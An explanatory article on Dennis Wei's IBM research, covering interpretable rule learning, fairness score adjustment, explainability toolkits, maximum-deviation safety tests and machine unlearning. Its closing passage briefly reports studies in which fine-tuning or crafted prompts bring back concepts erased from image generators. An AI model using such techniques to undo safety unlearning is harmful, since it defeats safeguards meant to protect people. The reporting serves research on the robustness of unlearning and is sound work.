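# Dennis Wei's research at IBM on interpretable machine learning and language models

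## From signal processing to readable rules, up to 2019

Dennis Wei is a machine learning researcher in IBM's trustworthy AI group. Lenders, doctors and courts increasingly consult models that learn from past cases, and many of these models give answers without reasons a person could check. Wei works on this problem. IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* links public trust in such systems to the ability to look inside them and understand why they reached a result. Wei's papers, nearly all co-written, first dealt with models short enough to read. The recent ones listed on the ACL Anthology's page *Dennis Wei* deal with large language models, which are neural networks trained on text that generate text in reply to a prompt.

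Wei earned bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2006, a master's in 2007 and a doctorate in electrical engineering in 2011, according to Wei's own biography. Alan Oppenheim supervised the doctorate in MIT's Digital Signal Processing Group. Wei was then a postdoctoral fellow with Alfred Hero at the University of Michigan, according to Wei's home page, before joining IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York.

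Wei's doctoral work was in signal processing, but its method carried over to the later work on trustworthy AI. A digital filter computes each output as a weighted sum of input samples, and every non-zero weight adds to the cost of building it. Wei (2011), in *Design of Discrete-Time Filters for Efficient Implementation*, looked for filters with as few non-zero weights as possible that still met a limit on error. Some of the algorithms were fast but came without guarantees. Others used branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards a case when a bound proves it cannot beat the best solution so far. The bounds came largely from relaxations, which are easier versions of the problem with some requirement dropped. The later work on rules also balances complexity against error, but it limits complexity and minimizes error.

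### Black boxes and readable models

A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes to assign each new case to a class, such as "will repay" or "will not repay". Some of the most accurate classifiers are very hard to follow. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of a hundred or more decision trees. Such a model is in effect a black box, because a user can get outputs from it but cannot see or follow its workings. An interpretable model is one that a person can read in full, such as a short list of rules.

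There are two ways to explain a machine learning model's predictions. One is to train a black box and then apply a separate method to explain its outputs, which researchers call post hoc explanation. That explanation may differ from what the black box computes. The other is to train a readable model from the start, which serves as its own explanation but may be less accurate. In *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2016) chose the second approach, citing trust, safety and the ability to audit and debug. Wei and coauthors returned to the safety argument in 2022. The 2016 paper also uses the number of conditions in a rule as a proxy for how hard it is to read, a convention that the later papers follow.

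### Boolean rules by column generation

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, learned classifiers that are ORs of ANDs. Each rule joins a few conditions with AND, and the classifier labels a case positive if it satisfies at least one rule. One of their examples labels an applicant high risk if they have fewer than five accounts, or if they have seven or more accounts and over 1,000 dollars of debt. The rules have no order, so a reader doesn't have to remember that every earlier rule failed, as they would with an if-else list.

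The method first turns all data into yes-or-no conditions, comparing a number such as debt with a series of thresholds. Choosing the rules is then an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must take whole values. Let $P$ be the training cases whose true answer is yes and $Z$ those whose true answer is no. Let $K$ be the set of all possible rules and $K_i$ the rules that case $i$ satisfies. The variable $w_k$ is 1 if rule $k$ enters the classifier and 0 if it does not, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the classifier misses yes-case $i$. The program is

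$$\min \; \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\; (i \in P), \qquad \sum_{k \in K} c_k w_k \le C, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0, \quad w_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first sum counts the missed yes-cases. The second counts each no-case once for every chosen rule it satisfies, so a single false alarm can count more than once. Their total is called the Hamming loss. A rule's complexity $c_k$ is one plus its number of conditions, and the user sets the limit $C$ on the total complexity of the chosen rules.

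An invented example makes the accounting concrete. Six people took out loans, and suppose that only three rules for predicting repayment exist.

| Applicant | Outcome | History rule: low debt AND long history | Debt rule: low debt | Job rule: steady job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | repaid | no | no | yes |
| 4 | repaid | no | no | yes |
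| 5 | defaulted | no | yes | no |
| 6 | defaulted | no | yes | yes |
| *Complexity* | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

With a complexity limit of 5, the best choice is the history rule plus the job rule. Together they cover everyone who repaid and wrongly accept only applicant 6, for a loss of 1. The debt rule plus the job rule has a complexity of only 4, but its loss is 3 because applicant 5 adds 1 and applicant 6, who satisfies both rules, adds 2.

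A person can check every combination of three rules, but real data produce far too many rules for that, because any subset of the conditions can form a rule and each extra condition doubles the number of possible rules. Twenty conditions give more than a million rules, and a credit dataset with 23 numerical features, each cut at nine thresholds in both directions, has about 400 conditions. Several earlier methods first collected frequently satisfied rules and then selected among them, which risked leaving out the best ones.

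Column generation instead starts from a handful of rules and adds another only when it would improve the solution. The first step is to relax the program by letting each $w_k$ take fractional values, which turns it into a linear program, a much easier kind of problem. The solver works out the best fractional solution for the rules at hand. Along with it come two kinds of prices: $\mu_i$, the worth of covering yes-case $i$, and $\lambda$, the worth of one more unit of complexity. These prices give any absent rule a "reduced cost":

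$$(\text{no-cases it covers}) \; - \; (\text{sum of } \mu_i \text{ over the yes-cases it covers}) \; + \; \lambda \times (\text{its complexity}).$$

If a rule's reduced cost is negative, adding the rule may lower the loss. Finding the rule with the lowest reduced cost is called the "pricing problem". It is also an integer program, but it needs only one variable for each condition and one for each training case, whereas listing all the rules would need one for every combination of conditions. The algorithm adds the rule it finds, solves the relaxation again, and repeats until no remaining rule has a negative reduced cost.

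Suppose the loan example begins with only the history and debt rules. The best solution uses the history rule alone, with a loss of 2 because applicants 3 and 4 remain uncovered. Covering either would reduce the loss by 1, so $\mu_3 = \mu_4 = 1$. Applicants 1 and 2 are already covered and add no loss, so $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0$. The solution uses only 3 of the 5 units of complexity allowed, so $\lambda = 0$. The job rule covers one defaulter and applicants 2, 3 and 4, so its reduced cost is $1 - (0 + 1 + 1) + 0 = -1$. Adding it to the available rules lowers the loss to 1.

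The relaxation also bounds how far a rule set can be from the best one. Fractional solutions include all the whole-number ones, so the relaxed optimum over all rules cannot exceed the true optimum, and since losses are whole numbers, it can be rounded up. In the example, the relaxed optimum is 1 and the chosen pair attains 1, so no better choice exists. When the relaxed solution stays fractional, the solver picks the best whole-number combination of the rules generated so far, and a better search could reduce the loss by at most the difference between that combination's loss and the bound. A weaker bound holds if the process stops early. With $z$ the current relaxed optimum and $z_{CG}$ the lowest reduced cost, the best possible loss is at least $z + (C/2)\,z_{CG}$, rounded up, because every rule uses at least two units of complexity and so at most $C/2$ more can enter. After the first round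 of the example, this comes to $2 - 2.5$, which rounds up to zero and excludes nothing.

Dash and colleagues tested the method on 15 datasets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository and one credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO. They compared it with three other methods that trade accuracy against simplicity, namely Bayesian Rule Sets and two methods from earlier work by Su and colleagues, which Wei co-wrote. Column generation gave the best trade-off across the whole range of complexity limits on 8 of the 16 datasets, while no other method did so on more than two. It did less well on the two datasets with the most features, and on some others another method was more accurate when the rules had to be very short.

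A second experiment tuned each method for accuracy alone and added RIPPER, a 1995 rule learner built for accuracy, and random forests as a black-box benchmark. The table gives test accuracy for six of the datasets, with complexity (rules plus conditions) in parentheses.

| Dataset | Column generation | RIPPER | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 71.7% (13.3) | 71.8% (88.1) | 73.1% |
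| Bank marketing | 90.0% (9.9) | 89.9% (56.4) | 88.7% |
| MAGIC telescope | 85.3% (93.0) | 84.5% (177.3) | 86.6% |
| Adult | 83.5% (88.0) | 83.6% (133.3) | 84.7% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% (11.3) | 79.3% (16.0) | 82.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% (32.0) | 98.2% (32.9) | 98.8% |

Column generation was more accurate than RIPPER on seven datasets, less accurate on eight and equal on one, and it never trailed by more than a percentage point. Many of these differences are within the sampling error. Its advantage is that it produces shorter rules, especially on the credit and marketing data. Random forests were more accurate on 11 of the 16 datasets, by less than four points each time. Tic-tac-toe has an exact answer, the eight ways to get three in a row, and only column generation found it every time. The experiments measured simplicity by counting, not by having people read the rules, and a classifier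 of complexity 93 would take patience to read.

All three reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018), liked the paper, but their main worry was scale. One suspected that the pricing problem is computationally intractable in general and noted that on big datasets the solver can fail to return any new rule. Another wrote that "truly large problems will overwhelm current LP-solvers" (software for linear programs). To handle larger datasets, the method uses time limits, a quick search over rules of up to five conditions, and random samples of a couple of thousand cases. These shortcuts keep it competitive but give up the guarantee. Among the harder small datasets, Dash and colleagues report optimal or near-optimal training solutions for heart disease, liver disorders and blood transfusion (within 0.7 percent for the last, at a limit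 of 15). They report none for the medium and large datasets. The guarantee also concerns Hamming loss on the training data, not accuracy on new cases.

A reviewer also found five minutes of training oddly short, since a bank that wanted a fraud detector it could understand would willingly wait days. The published paper justifies the limit by saying that the tests repeated the training many times and that the team wanted to show that integer programming works with limited computation. It acknowledges that the even shorter limits used when tuning for accuracy made the solutions worse. The datasets were the usual ones for rule learning. A reviewer doubted that the method would help with standard tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, and this objection went unanswered. The method probably would not help, at least directly, because a condition on a single pixel means little to a reader.

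### Weighted rules in a regression

A rule set outputs only yes or no, but a lender may want a probability, and a health insurer may want an amount of money. Wei led *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (Wei, Dash and colleagues, 2019), which kept the rules but gave each one a weight in a regression. The model adds up the weights of the rules that a case satisfies to get a score, $\eta = \sum_k \beta_k A_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the weight of rule $k$ and $A_k$ is 1 if the case satisfies that rule and 0 otherwise. Linear regression uses the score itself as the prediction, and logistic regression converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

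In the loan example, with invented weights, the score starts at a baseline of −0.5 and increases by 1.2 if an applicant satisfies the history rule and by 0.8 if they satisfy the job rule. Applicant 2 satisfies both rules and scores 1.5, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 82 percent. Applicant 6 satisfies only the job rule and scores 0.3, or 57 percent. The earlier rule set accepted both applicants without distinguishing between them.

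Training minimizes prediction error plus a penalty on each weight, which grows with the number of conditions in the rule and pushes most weights to exactly zero. Column generation again supplies the rules. For a rule that is not yet in the model, the algorithm computes how the objective would change if its weight rose slightly from zero:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i a_{ik} + \lambda_k,$$

where $r_i$ is the current prediction minus the true value for case $i$, $a_{ik}$ marks whether the case satisfies the rule, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty. A negative value means the rule picks out cases that the model currently underpredicts, by enough to pay for its own complexity. Reversing the sign of $r_i$ gives the test for a negative weight. After each addition the algorithm refits all the weights, so a rule that looked useful early on can shrink or drop out. Boosting, the usual alternative,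 adds rules one at a time and leaves the old ones as they are.

The experiments covered the same 16 classification datasets and eight regression problems. Wei and colleagues measured classification performance with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. The version that combined rules with raw numerical features had the best average rank of eight methods, ahead of support vector machines and boosted trees, two standard black-box methods, though its lead over either was not statistically significant. RuleFit, the closest earlier method, needed three to four times as many rules for classification. Regression results were more uneven. On bike rentals, the new method explained about 69 percent of the variance and boosted trees 84 percent, while on Parkinson's disease data the new method explained 46 percent and boosted trees 29 percent.

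Weighted models are harder to read than rule sets. In a rule set, one satisfied rule determines the prediction and can serve as the reason for it. In a weighted model, the reader has to add up every rule that applies, some of which support opposite predictions. Weighted models also have more rules. Tuned for accuracy, they had a weighted count (one per rule plus 0.2 per condition) of about 50 to 70 on the credit data, about 200 on the telescope data and over 1,200 on a dataset of musk molecules. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that accuracy tends to rise steeply with the first rules and then level off, so a few tens of rules may come close to the maximum. They add that a reader can start with the largest weights and plot all the single-condition rules for a feature as one curve. That is reasonable advice for an analyst, though it amounts to reading a summary of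 the model. The 2018 paper took a stricter view of readability, noting in its supplement that even plain logistic regression may not count as interpretable in many fields.

### The FICO challenge

The credit data came from the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest that FICO (2018) announced in April 2018 with partners that included Berkeley, Oxford and MIT. Entrants received 23 numerical features from the credit histories of 10,459 people and had to build an accurate and explainable model that predicted who would repay. According to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, the intended audience for the explanations included consumers who wanted to know why a lender had turned them down.

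The scoring used a different audience. When FICO announced the winners, it said the evaluation considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field and did not see the model's prediction, and how long that person needed to go through them. This test favors short explanations that lead a reader to the right answer without help. It does not measure how useful they would be to a refused applicant.

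IBM's team won, with Wei as a co-winner, and FICO also honored teams from Duke University and New York University. The Duke group chose to build a model that was readable as a whole, rather than a black box explained afterwards. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reported that this model matched the accuracy of other models. FICO's vice president Jari Koister concluded that the winners had shown "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". Duke's entry instead supports the conclusion that the complexity may be unnecessary on these data.

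Dash and colleagues published a rule set for the FICO data that predicts repayment for two groups. The first has at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk score of at least 70 (higher is better) and a revolving balance of at most 63 percent of the credit limit. The second has at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk score of at least 76 and a balance of at most 78 percent of the limit. A NeurIPS reviewer had called the example "kind of useless" without an explanation, and the published paper explains that people with fewer accounts and more debt are riskier, so they need a higher risk score. Rule sets learned this way averaged 71.7 percent accuracy on the FICO data, 1.4 points below a random forest of 100 trees.

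## Fairness, explanation tools and safety tests, 2017 to 2023

A rule set that anyone can read may still treat groups unequally, and many organizations already run a model they do not want to replace. From 2017 on, Wei and coauthors also worked on correcting, explaining and testing other kinds of models.

### Fairer scores

In 2017 Flavio Calmon, Wei and colleagues published a method that edits training data, both the features and the recorded outcomes, so that a model trained on them discriminates less. In *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (2019), Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Calmon showed that, under their measures of fairness and accuracy, adjusting the model's score is enough, and editing the features as well brings no further gain. The score is the model's predicted probability of a positive outcome, such as repayment.

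Let $r(x)$ be the original score of a person with features $x$, and $r'(x)$ the adjusted one. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not unfairly depend. The method solves

$$\min_{r'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-r(X)\log r'(X) - (1-r(X))\log(1-r'(X))\big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[r'(X) \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[r'(X)]\,\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

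The objective, called cross-entropy, grows as the new scores move away from the old ones. The constraint keeps each group's average score within $\epsilon$ of the overall average. A second version applies the same limit separately to people who repaid and people who did not, which lets average scores differ between groups whose actual repayment rates differ.

The solution has a closed form:

$$r'(x) = \frac{1+\mu(x)-\sqrt{(1+\mu(x))^2-4\,r(x)\,\mu(x)}}{2\mu(x)},$$

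with $r'(x) = r(x)$ when $\mu(x)=0$. A positive $\mu$ lowers the score and a negative $\mu$ raises it. If the model may use the protected attribute, the first version gives everyone in a group the same $\mu$, so the ranking within each group stays the same. Fitting the method means finding one number per group, or two in the second version.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and everyone in the first scores 0.60 and everyone in the second 0.40. Each group's average is 0.10 from the overall average of 0.50. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the best adjustment moves the scores to 0.55 and 0.45, which corresponds to $\mu$ of about 0.20 for the first group and −0.20 for the second.

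Wei and coauthors compared the method with ten others on data about income, criminal reoffending, German credit and medical spending. Its scores balanced fairness and accuracy at least as well as those of any other method, with a slight exception on the medical data. When a threshold was used to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, the method performed nearly as well as the best alternative, but it could not reduce unfairness as much as some others on the income data. The strongest alternative retrained the model nearly 30 times on average, whereas adjusting the scores requires only one training run.

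The fairness guarantee applies only to scores, and only if they are accurate probabilities. Wei and colleagues warn that it may no longer hold once a threshold is applied to the scores, or if the population changes after training. The threshold problem matters to lenders because they must ultimately approve or reject each loan.

IBM released an open-source fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360, in 2018. Wei did not co-write the toolkit's paper, though Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and other frequent coauthors did. The datasets and two of the rival methods in the score-adjustment study came from the toolkit.

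In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied the fairness of language models that flag toxic comments. They trained 14 models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two sets of online posts. They compared error rates on posts that mention religion, race or gender with those on posts that do not. Their fairness gap is the larger of two differences between these groups, one in the share of toxic posts caught and the other in the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged.

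Fairness varied more than accuracy. When the team changed only the random seed, which sets some starting weights and the order of the training examples, one model's balanced accuracy on hate-speech data stayed between 79 and 80 percent, while its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. On a much larger set of news comments, more training data kept narrowing the gap after accuracy had leveled off, but the hate-speech data showed no such pattern. Fairness depended little on model size. Choosing a model on accuracy alone therefore does little to ensure that it is fair.

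Adjusting the scores helped unevenly. For BERT, a widely used language model, it cut the gap on news comments from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. These groups are based on the topics a post mentions. The data do not record who wrote each post, so the results show little about bias against particular writers.

### Explanations for different audiences

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which lists Wei among its 20 authors, introduced AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM. The toolkit is based on the premise that a rejected loan applicant, a loan officer and a regulator need different explanations. Users choose a method by answering a short tree of questions: whether the explanation should be fixed or interactive, whether it is about the data or the model, and, if it is about the model, whether it covers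 one prediction ("local") or the whole model ("global"). Another question is whether the model is readable itself, supplies its own explanations or needs a post hoc method. A rejected applicant, for instance, needs a fixed, local, post hoc explanation based on features of the application.

The first release had eight methods:

| Method | What it explains | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean rules by column generation | Whole model | A short rule set |
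| Generalized linear rule models | Whole model | Weighted rules |
| ProfWeight | Whole model | A simple model improved with help from a neural network |
| TED | One prediction | A reason of the kind people supplied in training |
| Contrastive explanations | One prediction | Features that suffice for the result, and features that must be absent |
| Contrastive explanations for complex images | One prediction | The same, in terms of recognizable attributes |
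| ProtoDash | Data or one prediction | Representative or similar cases |
| DIP-VAE | Data | High-level features of images |

Wei co-wrote the original papers on TED and the two rule methods. The toolkit's version of the 2018 Boolean rule method replaces the integer-programming solver, which can be too expensive for users, with a quick search that cannot prove that no better rule exists. In tests, this version did worse than the original but better than older rule learners.

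Two metrics score local explanations that rank features by importance. To measure faithfulness, the software replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value and checks whether replacing the top-ranked features reduces the predicted probability most. To measure monotonicity, it starts from neutral values, restores the supporting features from least to most important, and checks whether the probability keeps rising. Arya and colleagues treat both metrics as proxies and call human evaluation the usual gold standard.

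TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, trains a model to give a reason with each decision. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare the method to training a new loan officer, who learns from a supervisor both what to decide and what reason to give. Each training case has features, a label and an explanation, such as "insufficient salary". The simplest version merges the label and explanation into one class, such as "reject, insufficient salary", and trains any ordinary classifier to predict it. A final step splits the predicted class back into a decision and a reason.

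Since few datasets contain explanations, Hind and colleagues generated them. For tic-tac-toe, they took the reasons for moves from four simple rules, and a neural network predicted both the right move and the right reason 96.3 percent of the time. Training on reasons also raised its accuracy on moves from 96.5 to 97.4 percent. For the FICO credit data, the reasons came from IBM's two winning rules, and a random forest got them right 99.4 percent of the time. This was an easy test, because the team had changed every label that disagreed with the rules, more than a quarter of the total, so the forest only had to rediscover two short rules. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high.

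Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, trained models to explain their decisions about chemical odors and skin cancer, and accuracy improved in some cases. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) added an algorithm that handles training data with some explanations missing.

The main objection to TED is that the model learns to repeat explanations without revealing how it decides. A model could reject an applicant because of an unnoticed pattern in the data and still output "insufficient salary", because people gave that reason in similar cases. Hind and colleagues concede that TED "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model". They argue that applicants and doctors need a justification in familiar terms more than an account of the algorithm. They also see an advantage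 for auditing, since the training data list every reason the system can give. But that list does not show which factors drive the decisions, which an auditor needs to know.

### Maximum deviation as a safety test

An explanation that doesn't match how a model works is most dangerous on unusual inputs, because it may make a case look harmless when the model's output is extreme. Several researchers had argued on such grounds that interpretable models are safer than black boxes with post hoc explanations. Wei, Nair and colleagues tried to quantify that argument in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022).

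Their test compares the model under review, $f$, with a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe. It looks for the input on which the two differ most:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between two outputs, such as the gap between two predicted probabilities. The reference could be an established formula such as a credit score, a readable model that experts have checked, or an older system with a long record of use. The certification set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input the model might receive, however improbable, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Wei and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely each input is, because harmful outputs often come from cases that nobody anticipated in the data.

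Decision trees are the easiest case. A tree sorts inputs into "leaves", each with a single output. Suppose a lender's reference tree gives a 0.8 probability of approval if debt payments take up at most 50 percent of income, and 0.2 otherwise. A new tree gives 0.3 to anyone earning under $40,000. Above that income it gives 0.9 if the debt ratio is at most 60 percent, and 0.4 otherwise. Within each overlap of two leaves, both outputs are constant:

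| New tree's leaf | Debt ratio up to 50% (reference 0.8) | Debt ratio over 50% (reference 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000 (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Higher income, debt ratio up to 60% (0.9) | 0.1 | **0.7** |
| Higher income, debt ratio over 60% (0.4) | no overlap | 0.2 |

The maximum deviation is 0.7, for people who earn at least $40,000 and have a debt ratio between 50 and 60 percent. Five comparisons cover every possible applicant, even if the test data contain nobody in that range. In general, the number of comparisons is at most the product of the two trees' leaf counts.

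An additive model sums one curve per feature, $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and may convert the total into a probability. Within one leaf of a reference tree, the reference output is constant, so the largest deviation occurs where the sum is highest or lowest. If each feature can vary independently, then

$$\max_x \sum_j f_j(x_j) = \sum_j \max_{x_j} f_j(x_j),$$

and a computer can treat the features one at a time. With ten features of ten possible values each, that takes 100 evaluations instead of ten billion.

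Tree ensembles, such as random forests, are harder because the search must pick one leaf from every tree so that all the leaves overlap. The algorithm uses a form of branch-and-bound, as Wei's thesis did. It adds one tree at a time, and its bound is an optimistic estimate of the deviation the remaining trees could still produce. If stopped early, it still gives a lower and an upper bound.

For a black box, the only option is to try inputs and see what comes out. Wei and colleagues used known results on such searches to bound the shortfall after $q$ queries, meaning the difference between the true maximum and the best value found. If either model is a black box, the bound shrinks in proportion to

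$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{1/(\upsilon+2)},$$

where $\upsilon$ is larger when more of the input space comes close to the maximum. If both models consist of a few known pieces with limited slopes, the bound shrinks in proportion to $(\pi/q)^{1/(d+2)}$, where $\pi$ is the number of overlapping pieces and $d$ the number of features. The number $\upsilon$ can be much larger than $d$. With $d=2$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries, whereas with $\upsilon=6$ it takes more than 256 times as many.

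These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title may suggest. They show that certain structures make a model easier to check, and many readable models have those structures. A tree with thousands of leaves is easy for a computer to check but too large for a person to read. Wei and colleagues note that the faster search would also apply to neural networks with limited slopes, which are not readable either. Readable models are also not always closer to the reference. On loans from the company Lending Club, logistic regression deviated much more than an additive model, probably because its straight lines keep rising or falling at extreme values while the additive model's curves are bounded.

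### The mortgage case

The main case study used US mortgage applications from 2018, of which lenders approved nearly 93 percent. The reference model was a decision tree with eight leaves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials, was 70.9 percent. The model under review was an additive model with a balanced accuracy close to 72.3 percent, the highest that models of its type reached. Wei and colleagues searched first among the test applicants and then in boxes around them, with a radius $r$ measured in standard deviations for numerical features.

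They first looked for cases in which the new additive model was far more favorable than the reference tree. In all of them, debt payments exceeded 52 percent of income, so the tree predicted a low chance of approval. All the applicants had also asked for preapproval, and the additive model gave that request a large positive weight. An expert might conclude that the tree is right to reject such risky applicants.

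The cases in which the new model was far less favorable point the other way. They all fell into one leaf of the tree, which gives every applicant a 65.2 percent chance of approval. As the search area grew, the worst case became steadily weaker:

| Feature | Among actual applicants | Search radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments / income | 46% | 52% |
| Loan / property value | 95% | 100 to 100.9% |
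| Property value | $415,000 | $120,000 |
| Income | $77,000 | at most $28,500 |

The new model lowers its prediction for the weaker applicants, while the tree's prediction stays the same. Here the large deviation may be a reason to improve the reference. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not necessarily a danger, and caution developers against simply choosing the model with the smallest one. On income data, the search led to an unexplained dip in the additive model's curve for capital losses between about $1,600 and $1,760.

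The mortgage experts in the paper are hypothetical, so the study does not show whether underwriters would find the worst cases useful. The method can also overstate the worst case, because simple certification sets allow impossible combinations, such as a female husband in the income data. And a company could choose a reference model that hides the new model's faults.

The largest gap concerns neural networks. As of 2022, methods for verifying them effectively compared one network with a constant, usually within small neighborhoods of known inputs. Wei and colleagues left a tailored method for comparing two models to future work. A post hoc explanation might seem to offer a way around this, with a simple model $\hat f$ standing in for the network. If $D$ behaves like a distance, then

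$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f,f_0) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(f,\hat f) + \max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D(\hat f,f_0).$$

The last term is easy to compute when both $\hat f$ and $f_0$ are simple. The middle term is the explanation's worst error, and it represents the gap in the original safety argument. Wei and colleagues knew of no post hoc method that guarantees a limit on this error. A more detailed stand-in may reduce it, but *ReasonX* (2026) notes that deeper stand-in trees also produce more complex explanations.

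Wei also worked on showing where two models disagree, rather than how much they can disagree. *What Changed?*, by Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, used a rule-based method. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, by Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), later approximated both models with one joint decision tree, which shares its first splits and then forks where the models diverge. In tests on 13 datasets, the joint tree described the differences concisely and predicted them as well as two separate trees did, but it too only approximates the models and carries no worst-case guarantee.

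## Unlearning, harm detection and steering, 2023 to 2026

A test or an explanation may show that a model has learned something it should not have, such as private data or how to produce nude images on request. Retraining a large model without that material would fix this but is very expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the chosen data or concepts. Wei has worked on unlearning since 2023 with Sijia Liu and others at Michigan State University, first for image models and then for language models.

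### SalUn

In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed making a neural network forget data by changing only the weights (the numbers it learns in training) that matter most for that data. The idea adapts saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photo, that most affect a model's output. Wei is the fifth of six authors.

The method starts from a forgetting loss $\ell_f$, which measures the model's error on the data to be forgotten. It then computes the gradient of this loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A large gradient of either sign means that the weight strongly affects how the model handles these data. A threshold $\gamma$ turns the gradients into a mask:

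$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial \ell_f / \partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_i$ is weight $i$ of the original model. Fan and colleagues found that the median works well as a threshold, which leaves half the weights free to change. The new weights are

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + m \odot \Delta\theta,$$

where $\theta_o$ are the original weights, $\Delta\theta$ are the changes and $\odot$ multiplies each change by its mask value. Here is the calculation for four weights with invented numbers. The gradients have sizes 0.90, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.20, so the median is 0.40.

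| Weight | Original value | Gradient | Mask | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | −1.20 | −0.05 | 0 | none | −1.20 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | none | 0.30 |

The changes come from a further round of training. For an image classifier, the method gives each image to be forgotten a random wrong label $y'$ and minimizes

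$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell_{CE}(\theta_u; x, y')\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_{CE}(\theta_u; x, y)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $D_f$ contains the images to be forgotten, and $D_r$ contains the remaining ones. The first term scrambles what the model learned about the images in $D_f$, and the second preserves its accuracy on those in $D_r$. The mask does not depend on the remaining images, so if a weight matters for both sets, only the second term protects it.

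Fan and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. They removed a random 10 or 50 percent of the training images and averaged ten runs. A good method should match the retrained model on every measure, including a membership inference attack, which is a test of whether an image can be identified as training data.

| Measure | Retrained, 10% removed | SalUn, 10% removed | Retrained, 50% removed | SalUn, 50% removed |
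|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forgotten images | 5.2% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy on remaining images | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.3% | 93.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| Membership attack score | 12.9% | 14.4% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Running time in minutes | 43.3 | 2.7 | 23.9 | 2.7 |

SalUn's average gap to retraining was 1.15 points with 10 percent removed and 2.65 points with 50 percent removed. The best existing methods had gaps of 2.26 and 3.72 points, and random labels without the mask had gaps of about 7. SalUn's 2.65-point average includes a loss of nearly six points of accuracy on the remaining images. The 0.2 percent gap highlighted in the paper's abstract covers only error on forgotten images, although the paper contains a warning against judging unlearning by a single measure.

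The same mask works on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Training makes the model treat the forgotten prompt like a different one, so a request for an airplane produces something else. Fan and colleagues removed ten object classes, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. On average, 99.8 percent of the images made from a forgotten prompt no longer showed the object, compared with 99.4 percent for Erased Stable Diffusion and 42.5 percent for Forget-Me-Not, two other unlearning methods. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so these results could not be compared with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. In a smaller diffusion model, replacing the gradient-based mask with a random one led to noisy or degraded images.

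The team also tried to remove nudity. They tested this with a public collection of prompts known to produce inappropriate images, and used software to detect exposed body parts. SalUn produced the fewest images containing nudity in every category.

Tests published after these 2023 results exposed weaknesses in this kind of unlearning. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) showed that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) can bring back erased concepts. In one example, which used a different erasure method, cars reappeared when the prompt asked for an airplane. *SAeUron* (2025) reported that prompts crafted to get around the erasure undid much of the effect of competing methods, which suggests that those methods mostly hide concepts rather than remove them.

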